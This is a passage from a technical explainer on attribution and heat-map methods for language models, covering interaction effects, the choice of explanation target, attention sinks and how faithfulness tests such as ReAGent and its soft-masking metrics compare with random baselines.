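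On DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, word-level ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its scores were less accurate than those for sentences, with lower rank correlations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations, which the experiment doesn't distinguish: a statement may depend on many words, which makes LASSO less suitable, or words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

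Sentences can interact as well, for example when several of them contain the same information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name this as a likely failure, and Pramanik and colleagues use it as an argument against ContextCite. A calculation shows how bad it could get. Suppose k sentences state the same fact, and the log odds of the answer are 4 if at least one of them is present and −4 if none is. A sentence then makes a difference only when all the other copies are missing, so its coefficient is 8 / 2ᵏ⁻¹. With unlimited ablations and no LASSO penalty, the fit gives:

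| Copies of the fact | Score for each copy | Sum of the scores | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 16% |

Deleting all the copies always lowers the log odds by 8, but deleting one of several changes nothing. The individual scores and the variance explained are the same if the answer instead needs all k sentences, as it might for a question that combines facts from several documents.

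Using few ablations adds another problem. With five copies of a fact, one ablation in 32 removes all of them on average. A sample of 32 has a 36% chance of including no such ablation, and the surrogate would then show no effect for any copy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to check the surrogate on a few ablations left out of the fit, but there is a 73% chance that none of ten such ablations removes all five copies. A user who suspects repetition should also delete all the similar sentences together.

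### Searching for interactions

A surrogate can include interactions if it has an efficient way to find the important ones. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which hides that the positive meaning comes from the two words together. A text with 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so testing each one isn't practical.

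SPEX writes the target as a sum of positive and negative terms, one for each set of words:

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k).

Here m records which words are present, k is a set of words, and ⟨m,k⟩ counts the words in k that are present. F(k) is the size of that set's term. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. The negation example needs only two terms:

f = (−1)ⁿ − (−1)ᵍ⁺ⁿ.

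The first term belongs to "not" and the second to the pair. They are the same size, so each accounts for half the variance, and an additive model can include only the first. SPEX assumes that real texts also have only a few large terms, most of which involve few words.

To find the large terms, SPEX chooses its masks so that each measurement adds many terms together. Since most terms are close to zero, a measurement often contains only one large term. SPEX then repeats the measurement with the presence of certain words reversed in every mask. Reversing a word changes the sign of the large term if, and only if, the word belongs to that term's set. Testing 1,000 words separately would take 1,000 reversals, so SPEX reverses groups of words chosen by an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a receiver repair a noisy message. The number of reversals then grows with the logarithm of the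 text's length. With the settings in the paper, 1,000 words still require tens of thousands of model runs, compared with 32 for the smallest version of ContextCite.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on film reviews, and with a 3-billion-parameter decoder-only Llama model on DROP and HotpotQA, the dataset of questions over several documents. They measured how much variance each surrogate explained on 10,000 new random masks per example. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than additive methods. On short inputs, methods that test every pair or larger group could be about as accurate, but the computation they needed grew rapidly with length.

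So interactions are measurable in generated text, and leaving them out reduces accuracy. The gain of up to 20% is small compared with the negation example, where adding an interaction term for the pair raises the variance explained from 50% to 100%. Either most texts are closer to additive than "not good", or SPEX finds only some of their interactions. The test averages over all possible masks, and a typical mask removes about half the words or sentences, so the results may not hold for small edits to a complete prompt.

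On HotpotQA, the interactions also overlapped with the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer, but this overlap only measures plausibility. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the annotators marked words without grouping them, while SPEX returns combinations, and that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets. It also notes that similar faithfulness is possible with a tenth of the model calls. A follow-up method, *ProxySPEX* (2025), aims for this kind of reduction in model calls and still assumes that only a few interactions matter.

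### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even for a model with a single input, one score may not show how the output changes when the input changes. The functions 2x and 6x − 4x² both equal 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 2 at the real input of x = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the input a score of 2 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first function and lowers the second.

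*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a much more general result for methods that are complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The models themselves can be nonlinear, and the class of possible models only has to be varied enough, roughly, to include pairs like the two functions above. Without strong further assumptions about the data or the training, there is no guarantee that someone using these scores will predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs better than by random guessing. The paper extends the result to finding a change that would reverse a decision and to detecting whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

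The same ambiguity affects words that are either present or absent. Compare the negation example with a second model in which "not" always lowers the target by 2 and "good" has no effect:

| Words present | Model with the interaction | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −2 |
| "not good" | −2 | −2 |

In both models, the Shapley values are 0 for "good" and −2 for "not". But deleting "not" from "not good" raises the target by 4 in the first model and by 2 in the second. Deleting "good" instead raises the target by 2 in the first model and doesn't change it in the second.

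The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but the scores may still do better than guessing on actual language models. The theorems also don't cover plain gradients or ContextCite's regression, because neither is complete. Plain gradients would distinguish 2x from 6x − 4x² at x = 1, although only for small changes. ContextCite's scores for three copies of the same fact, calculated above, add up to 6, although deleting all three copies lowers the log odds by 8.

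Dropping completeness alone doesn't remove the ambiguity, because an unpenalised linear fit also gives the two words the same scores in both models. However, the fit explains half the variance in the first model and all of it in the second, so its quality distinguishes the two models. To see the effect of a specific edit, such as deleting "not", a developer can run the model on the edited prompt.

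## Which output is the score about, and does it follow meaning?

Every score so far explains a single number, such as the log-probability of "leaves". For a spam classifier with two labels, that number reflects one decision, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and a single choice can determine grammar, topic and fact together. A prompt token can get a high score for influencing any of these.

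Suppose a prompt ends with "The parts of a plant with the most chloroplasts are the", and a hypothetical model has only four possible next tokens. Let a be 1 when "are" is present and 0 when it is blanked out, and define c the same way for "chloroplasts".

| Next token | Logit | Logit with both words present | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "leaves" | 4a + 2c | 6 | 86.5% |
| "roots" | 4a | 4 | 11.7% |
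| "leaf" | 2c | 2 | 1.6% |
| "root" | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

"Are" favours the plural, and "chloroplasts" favours leaves over roots. Input times gradient gives these scores, depending on the target:

| Target | "are" | "chloroplasts" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "leaves" | 4 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "leaves" | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Logit of "leaves" minus logit of "leaf" | 4 | 0 |
| Logit of "leaves" minus logit of "roots" | 0 | 2 |

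When the target is the logit, "are", which calls for a plural, scores twice as high as "chloroplasts", which supplies the fact. With the log-probability as the target, "chloroplasts" scores higher, because the two plurals already have 98% of the probability and a slightly stronger "are" would change little. Completely blanking "are" lowers the log-probability by 0.68, compared with 0.57 for "chloroplasts", so "are" ranks first again.

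The log-probability already compares "leaves" with every other token, weighting each by its probability. "Roots" has 87% of the probability not assigned to "leaves", so the log-probability mostly reflects the choice between those two words. In a real model, the comparison would include thousands of alternatives, and the heat map wouldn't show which of them dominated.

### Adding the same function to every logit

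The logit has a more basic problem. Add any function g of the input to all the logits, and the probabilities stay the same:

exp(z_w + g) / Σᵥ exp(z_v + g) = exp(g) exp(z_w) / (exp(g) Σᵥ exp(z_v)) = p(w).

But the gradient of the logit changes from ∇z_w to ∇z_w + ∇g. For example, let t be 1 when the prompt's opening "The" is present, and add 5t to all four logits. "The" now gets the highest score for "leaves", although it has no effect on what the model writes. The removal effect on the logit changes in the same way, so the problem isn't limited to gradients. The log-probability and the difference between any two logits don't change, because g cancels.

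A language model can easily contain such a function. Adding the same vector u to every row of the matrix that produces the logits adds u·h to every logit, where h is the final hidden state. If the model doesn't reuse this matrix for its input embeddings, its predictions don't change.

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude that a single logit's gradient is meaningless on its own. They hypothesize that such gradients look sensible in ordinary image classifiers because the logits implicitly model what images of each class look like. In their experiments, gradients became more explanatory when training strengthened this implicit model and less explanatory when training weakened it. A convincing logit map may therefore show what is typical of a class, which isn't necessarily what the classifier uses to tell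 it from other classes.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image network. After the network was deliberately altered, heat maps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while those based on probabilities stayed the same as before. Unaltered networks may behave better. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which also tests image networks, gradient methods located the relevant region better with logits than with probabilities. The algebra shows that a logit map can be arbitrarily wrong, but none of these experiments measures how large the shared part is in an ordinary language model.

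### Why this word instead of that one?

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the difference between two tokens as the target. They call the alternative token the foil. For input times gradient, the contrastive score of prompt token i is

eᵢ · ∇ᵢ(q(y) − q(f)),

where q(y) is the model's output for the chosen token and q(f) is its output for the foil. This equals the ordinary score for the chosen token minus the ordinary score for the foil. The same subtraction works for erasure, their name for replacing a token's embedding with zeros, but not for the norm of the gradient.

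Their main example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Without a foil, input times gradient gives the highest score to "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". With a foil, "dog" supports "barking" over "crying", and "stop" supports "barking" over "walking". Both foils also end in "-ing", so the comparison removes the evidence for the verb form.

To test this more widely, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. They selected 12 of its sets and wrote rules to mark the word that determines the right choice. For "Katherine can't help herself", with "himself" as the foil, that word is "Katherine". They then ranked the earlier words by score and averaged 1 divided by the marked word's rank. An average of 1 means that the marked word always came first. These are some of the results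 for GPT-2:

| Example, with the marked word and the prediction | Random scores | Input times gradient | Same, with a foil | Erasure | Same, with a foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "**Katherine** can't help **herself**" | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| "A **sketch** of lights **doesn't** appear" | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| "Phillip was lifting **this mouse**" | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
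| "… criticize **this** upset **child**" | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The foil helps in three rows and hurts in the "mouse" row, where the score without a foil is 0.98. The last row suggests that this score has little to do with grammar, because adding one adjective between "this" and the noun lowers it to 0.35, which is worse than random. Input times gradient probably favoured the most recent word, which happened to be the right one in the "mouse" row. Yin and Neubig also found that a foil usually helped more when the marked word was further from the prediction. On the "mouse" sentences, though, erasure with a foil did worse than random for GPT-2, while for GPT-Neo, another decoder-only model, the foil improved erasure from 0.55 to 0.76.

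These results measure agreement with English grammar, so they show plausibility more directly than faithfulness. GPT-2 could choose "herself" for a reason other than the name "Katherine".

A second experiment tests the model's behaviour more directly. Ten graduate students saw a text, two possible next words and sometimes a heat map, and guessed which word GPT-2 considered more likely. Over 4,000 guesses, they were right 61.4% of the time without a heat map. Input times gradient maps raised this to 64.0% without a foil and 65.6% with one, and erasure maps raised it to 63.1% and 64.6%. The foil's advantage of about 1.5 points was only just statistically significant. The foil improved the students' opinion of erasure much more. They called 46.5% of its maps useful without a foil and 64.9% with one.

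### Choosing the alternative

The scores now depend on the foil. In the plant example, "are" gets all the credit when the foil is "leaf", and "chloroplasts" gets it all when the foil is "roots". A developer could pick whichever foil produced the map they expected.

But the map depends on the foil in a systematic way. Yin and Neubig computed maps for frequent target words against 10,000 foils each, then grouped the foils that produced similar maps. For the target "he", feminine words such as "she" and "herself" formed a group. For "black", colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "Italian" another. GPT-2 seems to use different parts of a text to distinguish "black" from "green" and "black" from "Italian", so both maps can be right. Scores for the log-probability also depend on alternatives, weighted by the model's probabilities. Anyone publishing a heat map computed against a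 foil should name the foil, just as they should name the baseline for integrated gradients.

Finding a suitable foil is harder in practice. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers by small Qwen3 models, which are decoder-only. They looked for the first token where a response went wrong and a replacement that put the response back on a correct course. They required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1. They found such pairs for 41% of failures in mathematics, but for only 17% to 21% of failures in instruction following, coding and agentic tool use.

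In one failure, the user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The score compares the comma with a foil, "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should count against the comma, but it does so in the model with 4 billion parameters and not in the smallest one.

Tan and colleagues judged by hand that the heat maps alone revealed the cause of most of the selected failures. Mathematics was the exception, and many failures there remained unexplained even after they traced scores through the layers. For example, the smallest model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with 0 instead of 1, and scores on the prompt don't show how it computed the power. The maps were made with AttnLRP, which passes scores backward with special rules for attention, so the results are stronger evidence for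 the choice of target than for ordinary gradients.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) avoids choosing a foil by explaining the whole distribution over next tokens. Its Fisher Scope method finds the direction in the final hidden state that changes the distribution fastest, and scores each prompt token by how strongly a small change to it can push the state in that direction. An ordinary gradient of the change in the distribution wouldn't work, because the change has its minimum, zero, at the real input, so the gradient there is zero. Fisher Scope takes one backward pass, and adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the scores.

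They report that Fisher Scope and a related method for explaining the model's confidence beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset in tests that removed tokens. This target suits translation, where many continuations are acceptable. But it doesn't separate grammar from fact, because a token can score highly for its effect on either.

### Turning a whole passage into one number

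A summary or an answer of several sentences needs a single number before LIME or the Shapley value can explain it as a whole. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present MExGen, which removes sentences, phrases or words from the input and applies a "scalarizer" to the result. If the model's probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original output's tokens. If the model returns only text, MExGen has it write a new output from each shortened input, then compares this with the original output:

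| Scalarizer | How it compares the new text with the original |
|---|---|
| Sim | Similarity of the two texts' embeddings |
| BERT | Similarity of the best-matching tokens in the two texts |
| BART and SUMM | How probable the original text is to a second model that reads the new one |
| Log NLI | Log odds that the two texts imply each other, according to a classifier |

The scalarizer determines what counts as a change. If shortening the input changed the reply from "The answer is 4" to "The answer is 5", the embeddings of the two replies might still be very similar, although the replies contradict each other. The text-only scalarizers let the reply change, so they capture total influence, at least for the one reply that the model writes, whereas the log-probability scalarizer holds the text fixed.

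Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the scalarizers on DistilBART's news summaries by computing rank correlations between the resulting scores. The correlation was 0.95 between BART and SUMM, though both used the same second model, and 0.91 between BERT and Sim. The log-probability was the outlier, both here, where its correlations with the others were 0.43 to 0.58, and on questions answered by Flan-T5. It holds the text fixed, which may explain part of this gap, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

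Monteiro Paes and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring parts of the input and measured the effect on the output with several of the scalarizers. Scores usually did best when the same scalarizer produced and evaluated them. Scores produced with the log-probability also did well when evaluated with the other scalarizers, so the researchers recommend using it when it is available.

In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERT scalarizer better explained how the model had produced a summary, and 35% chose the log-probability. Respondents also preferred BERT overall, by 64% to 31%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures perceived faithfulness. Both DistilBART and Flan-T5 have a separate encoder for the input, so these comparisons may not carry over to decoder-only models.

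### First tokens, punctuation and frequent words

Heat maps of language models often give high scores to tokens with little meaning. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. In Llama 3.1 8B, *ADAG* (2026) attributed the activity of individual neurons to the input and found that most of the attribution in later layers went to this token. Tan and colleagues exclude BOS and other special tokens when they scale their heat maps, because these tokens often get disproportionately large scores, even with a foil.

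Both papers connect this with attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the heads in Llama and other widely used models. An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the first token is always available to receive the excess. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that, under the causal mask, the first token can't receive information from any other.

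A token's position and identity both affect whether it becomes an attention sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the BOS token with the 16th token of each text. The BOS token was still a sink in its new position, and in Llama 2 7B the sink measure for the first position fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. An ordinary opening word can therefore become a sink in a model without a BOS token.

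Scores from averaged attention weights are especially misleading because a token with a large weight may contribute almost nothing to the output. Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and gives "chloroplasts" a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10. The output is 1, all of it from "chloroplasts". If we delete the sink, "chloroplasts" gets the full weight and the output rises to 10, so the sink affects the strength of the output even though it adds no content.

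A high score for the first token can reflect real influence. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) removed the BOS token from a model that had always seen it in training. The attention sink disappeared, and the average loss per token rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. A removal score should be large here. But if every prompt starts with the same BOS token, the causal mask makes that token's internal vectors identical across prompts, so they can't carry the fact that leads to "leaves" in one prompt and "roots" in another.

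A user who wants to compare prompts can reasonably leave the BOS token in place and score only the other tokens. For input times gradient, this gives the same result as scoring every token and then dropping the BOS score. For integrated gradients the results differ, because interpolating the BOS token along with the others changes the gradients along the whole path. Excluding the opening token is riskier when it is an ordinary word, since its meaning may matter as well as its position.

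Punctuation raises similar problems. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found sinks on full stops, colons and line breaks in the middle of texts. MExGen and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) don't score punctuation, and *Aligning* leaves it out to reduce noise. This makes maps easier to read but hides any real effect punctuation has, such as when a line break leads the model to start a list.

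Some of the pattern comes from the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that, on artificial texts, attribution methods differ in which words, punctuation marks and positions they tend to rank first. Since the methods measure different quantities, their disagreement alone doesn't show which scores are wrong.

For frequent words such as "are" or "from", a foil provides a partial check. If the word's score disappears when the foil has the same grammatical form as the target, the word probably influenced the grammar. If the score stays high, the user can blank the word and see whether the difference between the target and foil logits changes.

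## How badly do these methods do when tested?

Researchers can check a single score by blanking a word and rerunning the model. To test a whole method, they repeat this check on hundreds of texts and compare the results with those from random scores. They need the comparison because removing enough tokens in any order ruins the model's answer, so even a useless ranking appears to have some effect.

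### Removing tokens and putting them back

To draw a deletion curve, the researcher starts with the full text, removes tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts with an empty text and adds the tokens in the same order. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. The area under each curve summarises the result.

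Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use a single cut instead of a curve. If R is the set of top-scoring tokens, such as the top 20%, then

comprehensiveness = p(y | X) − p(y | X without R),

sufficiency = p(y | X) − p(y | R alone).

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 with the full text, 0.3 without R and 0.8 with R alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

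For generated text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-k drop, which is comprehensiveness computed with the log-probability of the whole reply instead of p. They also use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the same rank correlation over random ablations used to evaluate ContextCite. A method that finds the three most important sentences but ranks the rest wrongly can do well on the top-3 drop and poorly on the LDS.

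### Text the model has never seen

In all these tests, the probability could also fall because the remaining text is broken. This is a particular risk for decoder-only models that were never trained on text with masked words.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured the problem on two versions of Gemma-2b, a decoder-only model. They fine-tuned one version to label texts and used the other, a general instruction-tuned model, as it came. They altered the highest-scoring tokens in film review sentences and counted how many altered sentences were less probable than 99% of the originals. About 1% of unaltered sentences would fail this check. The ranges cover three attribution methods and, in the last row, three editor models:

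| Treatment of the tokens | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replaced with an unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Attention to them set to zero | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Rewritten by an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

So the damage depends heavily on how the model was trained, even with the same architecture.

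The editor models in the last row are part of a test that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose instead of deletion. An editor is a second language model, trained to fill gaps with words that fit a given label. The test masks the top-scoring 10% of tokens, has the editor fill them so that the text fits the second most likely label, and checks whether Gemma changes its prediction. If it doesn't, the test masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. The fewer tokens the editor needs, the better the scores. These are the average percentages for the fine-tuned model, with 200 texts per dataset and a 1.4-billion-parameter editor:

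| Scores | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Input times gradient | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Removal of one token | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

On the two sets of film reviews, the plain gradient beats even direct removal, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP do no better than random scores. On news topics, no method does much better than random. These results don't fit well with the view that linear approximation makes scores bad, since the plain gradient is the most local approximation in the table. But integrated gradients had only five points on its path and a baseline of zeros. In the two-word example of saturation, even four points gave only 60% of the correct score, so the poor result may be due more to the settings than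 to the method.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that attribution methods were generally less effective on the instruction-tuned model. They see this as a challenge for using attribution on general-purpose models.

### Soft masks

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Two newer tests, soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, also use the sizes of the scores. They require every score sᵢ to lie between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps each entry of token i's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero, while soft comprehensiveness sets each entry to zero with probability sᵢ.

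Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted these tests from encoders to text generation. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, they found that the probability of one particular token often fell almost to zero after masking, whichever tokens were masked. They therefore compare the whole distribution over next tokens before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, P′) = √(½ Σ_w (√p(w) − √p′(w))²).

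The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible token. If a model has two options and their probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the distance is 0.32. Let H₀ be the distance when all the embeddings are zero, H_keep the distance in the sufficiency test, and H_remove the distance in the comprehensiveness test. Then

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀,

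Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀.

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for ordinary sufficiency. Soft-NS can't exceed 1, but Soft-NC can if a partly masked text changes the prediction more than a completely blank one does.

### ReAGent

Huang and Chan cite Zhao and Shan's paper for the claim that gradient methods become less faithful when decoder-only models generate text. The paper introduces ReAGent, which needs only the model's output probabilities. ReAGent starts with random scores. At each step, it picks 30% of the tokens at random and has RoBERTa, an encoder trained to fill in masked words, replace them. If the target's probability falls by Δp, every replaced token's running score goes up by

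log((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)),

and every other token's score goes down by the same amount. By default, ReAGent stops when it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the target still ranks among the model's top three predictions. A softmax then makes the scores add up to 1.

This procedure can quickly concentrate the scores on a few tokens. If Δp is 0.6, one step raises the replaced tokens' running scores by 1.39 and lowers the others by 1.39. After the softmax, the ratio of each replaced token's score to each unreplaced token's score is 16 times what it was before the step.

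Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on three GPT models and three OPT models, all decoder-only, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. There were three tasks:

- LongRA has 37 to 149 prompts per model. Each prompt contains a word such as "Japan" that should lead the model to predict a related word, "Tokyo", with an irrelevant sentence in between.
- TellMeWhy has 200 short stories, each followed by a question about why a character did something.
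- WikiBio has 238 openings of biographies for the model to continue.

They divided each result by the result for random scores and took the logarithm, so zero means no better than random. These are averages over the six models:

| Method | Soft-NC, LongRA | Soft-NC, TellMeWhy | Soft-NC, WikiBio | Soft-NS, LongRA | Soft-NS, TellMeWhy | Soft-NS, WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
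| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

The gradient methods look weak on sufficiency. Integrated gradients did not differ significantly from random scores in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Its results on comprehensiveness depended on the model family. It was significantly better than random in eight of nine combinations for GPT models but in only three of nine for OPT models, and all three were on LongRA.

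ReAGent leads every column, but its lead is less consistent for individual models. On WikiBio, the most open-ended task, integrated gradients scored higher than ReAGent on both measures for all three GPT models. ReAGent's results also varied with its settings. For the smallest GPT model on LongRA, Zhao and Shan list seven ReAGent runs with different settings. Their Soft-NC scores range from 1.48 to 4.01, and the main comparison uses the 4.01. Integrated gradients scored 1.83 on the same test, higher than three of the seven runs.

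A larger problem is that the methods' scores may not share a scale, which matters because soft tests use a score as the amount of text to mask. ReAGent's scores add up to 1, but Zhao and Shan don't state a common scale for the other methods, whose scores can be negative or greater than 1.

If random scores were also scaled to add up to 1 over a prompt of 36 tokens, the average length in LongRA, each token would score about 1/36. The comprehensiveness test would then remove about 3% of every embedding, which would probably hardly change the prediction. ReAGent's concentrated scores would remove most of one or two embeddings. Part of ReAGent's lead could therefore come from how concentrated its scores are, provided they fall on reasonably useful words.

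The size of the lead fits this explanation. If the logarithms are natural, 5.40 means ReAGent's masks moved the prediction about 220 times as far as random masks did. Since a Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, the random masks would have moved it by less than 0.005 on average.

### More words kept, better score

Huang and Chan published a correction for this kind of problem in *Grad-ELLM* in January 2026 and revised the paper in May. Their argument is clearest when the scores contain no information, such as when one method gives every word a score of 0.5 and another gives every word 0.1. A sufficiency test keeps half the text for the first method and a tenth for the second, so the first will usually leave the prediction closer to the original and get a higher Soft-NS.

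Their results for Llama on IMDb film reviews show how large the effect can be:

| Scores | Soft-NS | Soft-NC | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.132 | 0.005 | 80 |
| Saliency | 0.087 | 0.006 | 21 |
| Input times gradient | 0.086 | 0.006 | 19 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 0.006 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.005 | 18 |

Random scores do about 50% better on sufficiency, while keeping roughly four times as many words. The comprehensiveness results are harder to explain. On that metric, a higher average score removes more words, so random masks should have done much more damage, but they didn't.

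The correction chooses a share π of the text and raises every score to a power α, so that the average of the new scores equals π:

(s₁^α + … + sₙ^α) / n = π.

A program finds α by trial and error, separately for each text and method. Here are two invented lists of scores for four words, with π = 0.4:

| | Method A, original | Method A, α = 0.5 | Method B, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
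| Second word | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Third word | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fourth word | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expected words kept | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

At first, Method A keeps one word on average and Method B keeps 1.6. Taking the square root of A's scores raises its average to 1.6 too, without changing the order of the words. A still gives the first word a higher score than B does. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. Their masks blank a whole word or leave it unchanged, whereas Zhao and Shan's formula masks individual components of the embedding.

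The correction makes a list of scores equivalent to a list of their squares, since using a different α for each list turns both into the same numbers. It can't undo other choices, such as adding a constant to every score, and it leaves scores of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged, as any positive power would. Researchers also still have to choose how to map gradients to values between 0 and 1, because gradients aren't probabilities, and the result depends partly on that choice.

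### Two versions of the corrected results

The January version covers five datasets: IMDb, SST-2, yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, TellMeWhy and WikiBio. These are the averages:

| Scores | Llama, Soft-NS | Llama, Soft-NC | Mistral, Soft-NS | Mistral, Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Saliency | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| Input times gradient | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
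| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.906 | 0.335 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |

Random scores do better than all four gradient methods in three columns and about as well in the other. At face value, this is a very bad result for gradient methods, and the number of words can't explain it.

However, the BoolQ dataset has a large effect on the second column. With Llama on BoolQ, random scores got a Soft-NC of 2.38, so partial masks moved the prediction more than twice as far as blanking the entire input. Without BoolQ, the average is 0.75 for random scores and 0.78 for input times gradient, which reverses their order.

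Huang and Chan also ran deletion and insertion tests with Llama on the two sets of film reviews. They counted how often the predicted label changed, so a good method has a high value for deletion and a low one for insertion. The last column is the average corrected Soft-NS on the same two datasets:

| Scores | Deletion | Insertion | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.324 | 0.116 | 0.36 |
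| Attention, last layer | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| Input times gradient | 0.266 | 0.147 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.265 | 0.146 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.249 | 0.197 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.242 | 0.143 | 0.47 |
| Saliency | 0.234 | 0.160 | 0.46 |

Value zeroing, which blanks tokens one at a time and measures the effect, does best on deletion and insertion but worst on corrected Soft-NS. Random scores do best on Soft-NS and worst on insertion. It therefore means little to call one of these methods "more faithful" than another without naming the test. All four gradient methods beat random scores on insertion, but two do slightly worse than random on deletion.

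The May version instead reports that random scores perform poorly under the corrected tests. For one model, apparently Llama, input times gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients average about 0.50 on sufficiency, against 0.46 for ReAGent and 0.43 for random scores. For the other, apparently Mistral, saliency and input times gradient fall slightly below random scores on comprehensiveness.

If the May figures are right, three older gradient methods beat ReAGent on a version of the test that the ReAGent paper helped establish. The advantage over random scores is modest, though, and most methods have it only when more than half of the words stay in the text. A user who wants the five words that explain an answer needs a method that works when only a few words stay.

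The January and May versions come from the same research team and use the same basic correction, but gradient methods score mostly below random in one and mostly above random in the other. This disagreement is a reason for caution.

### Fixed and dynamic routing

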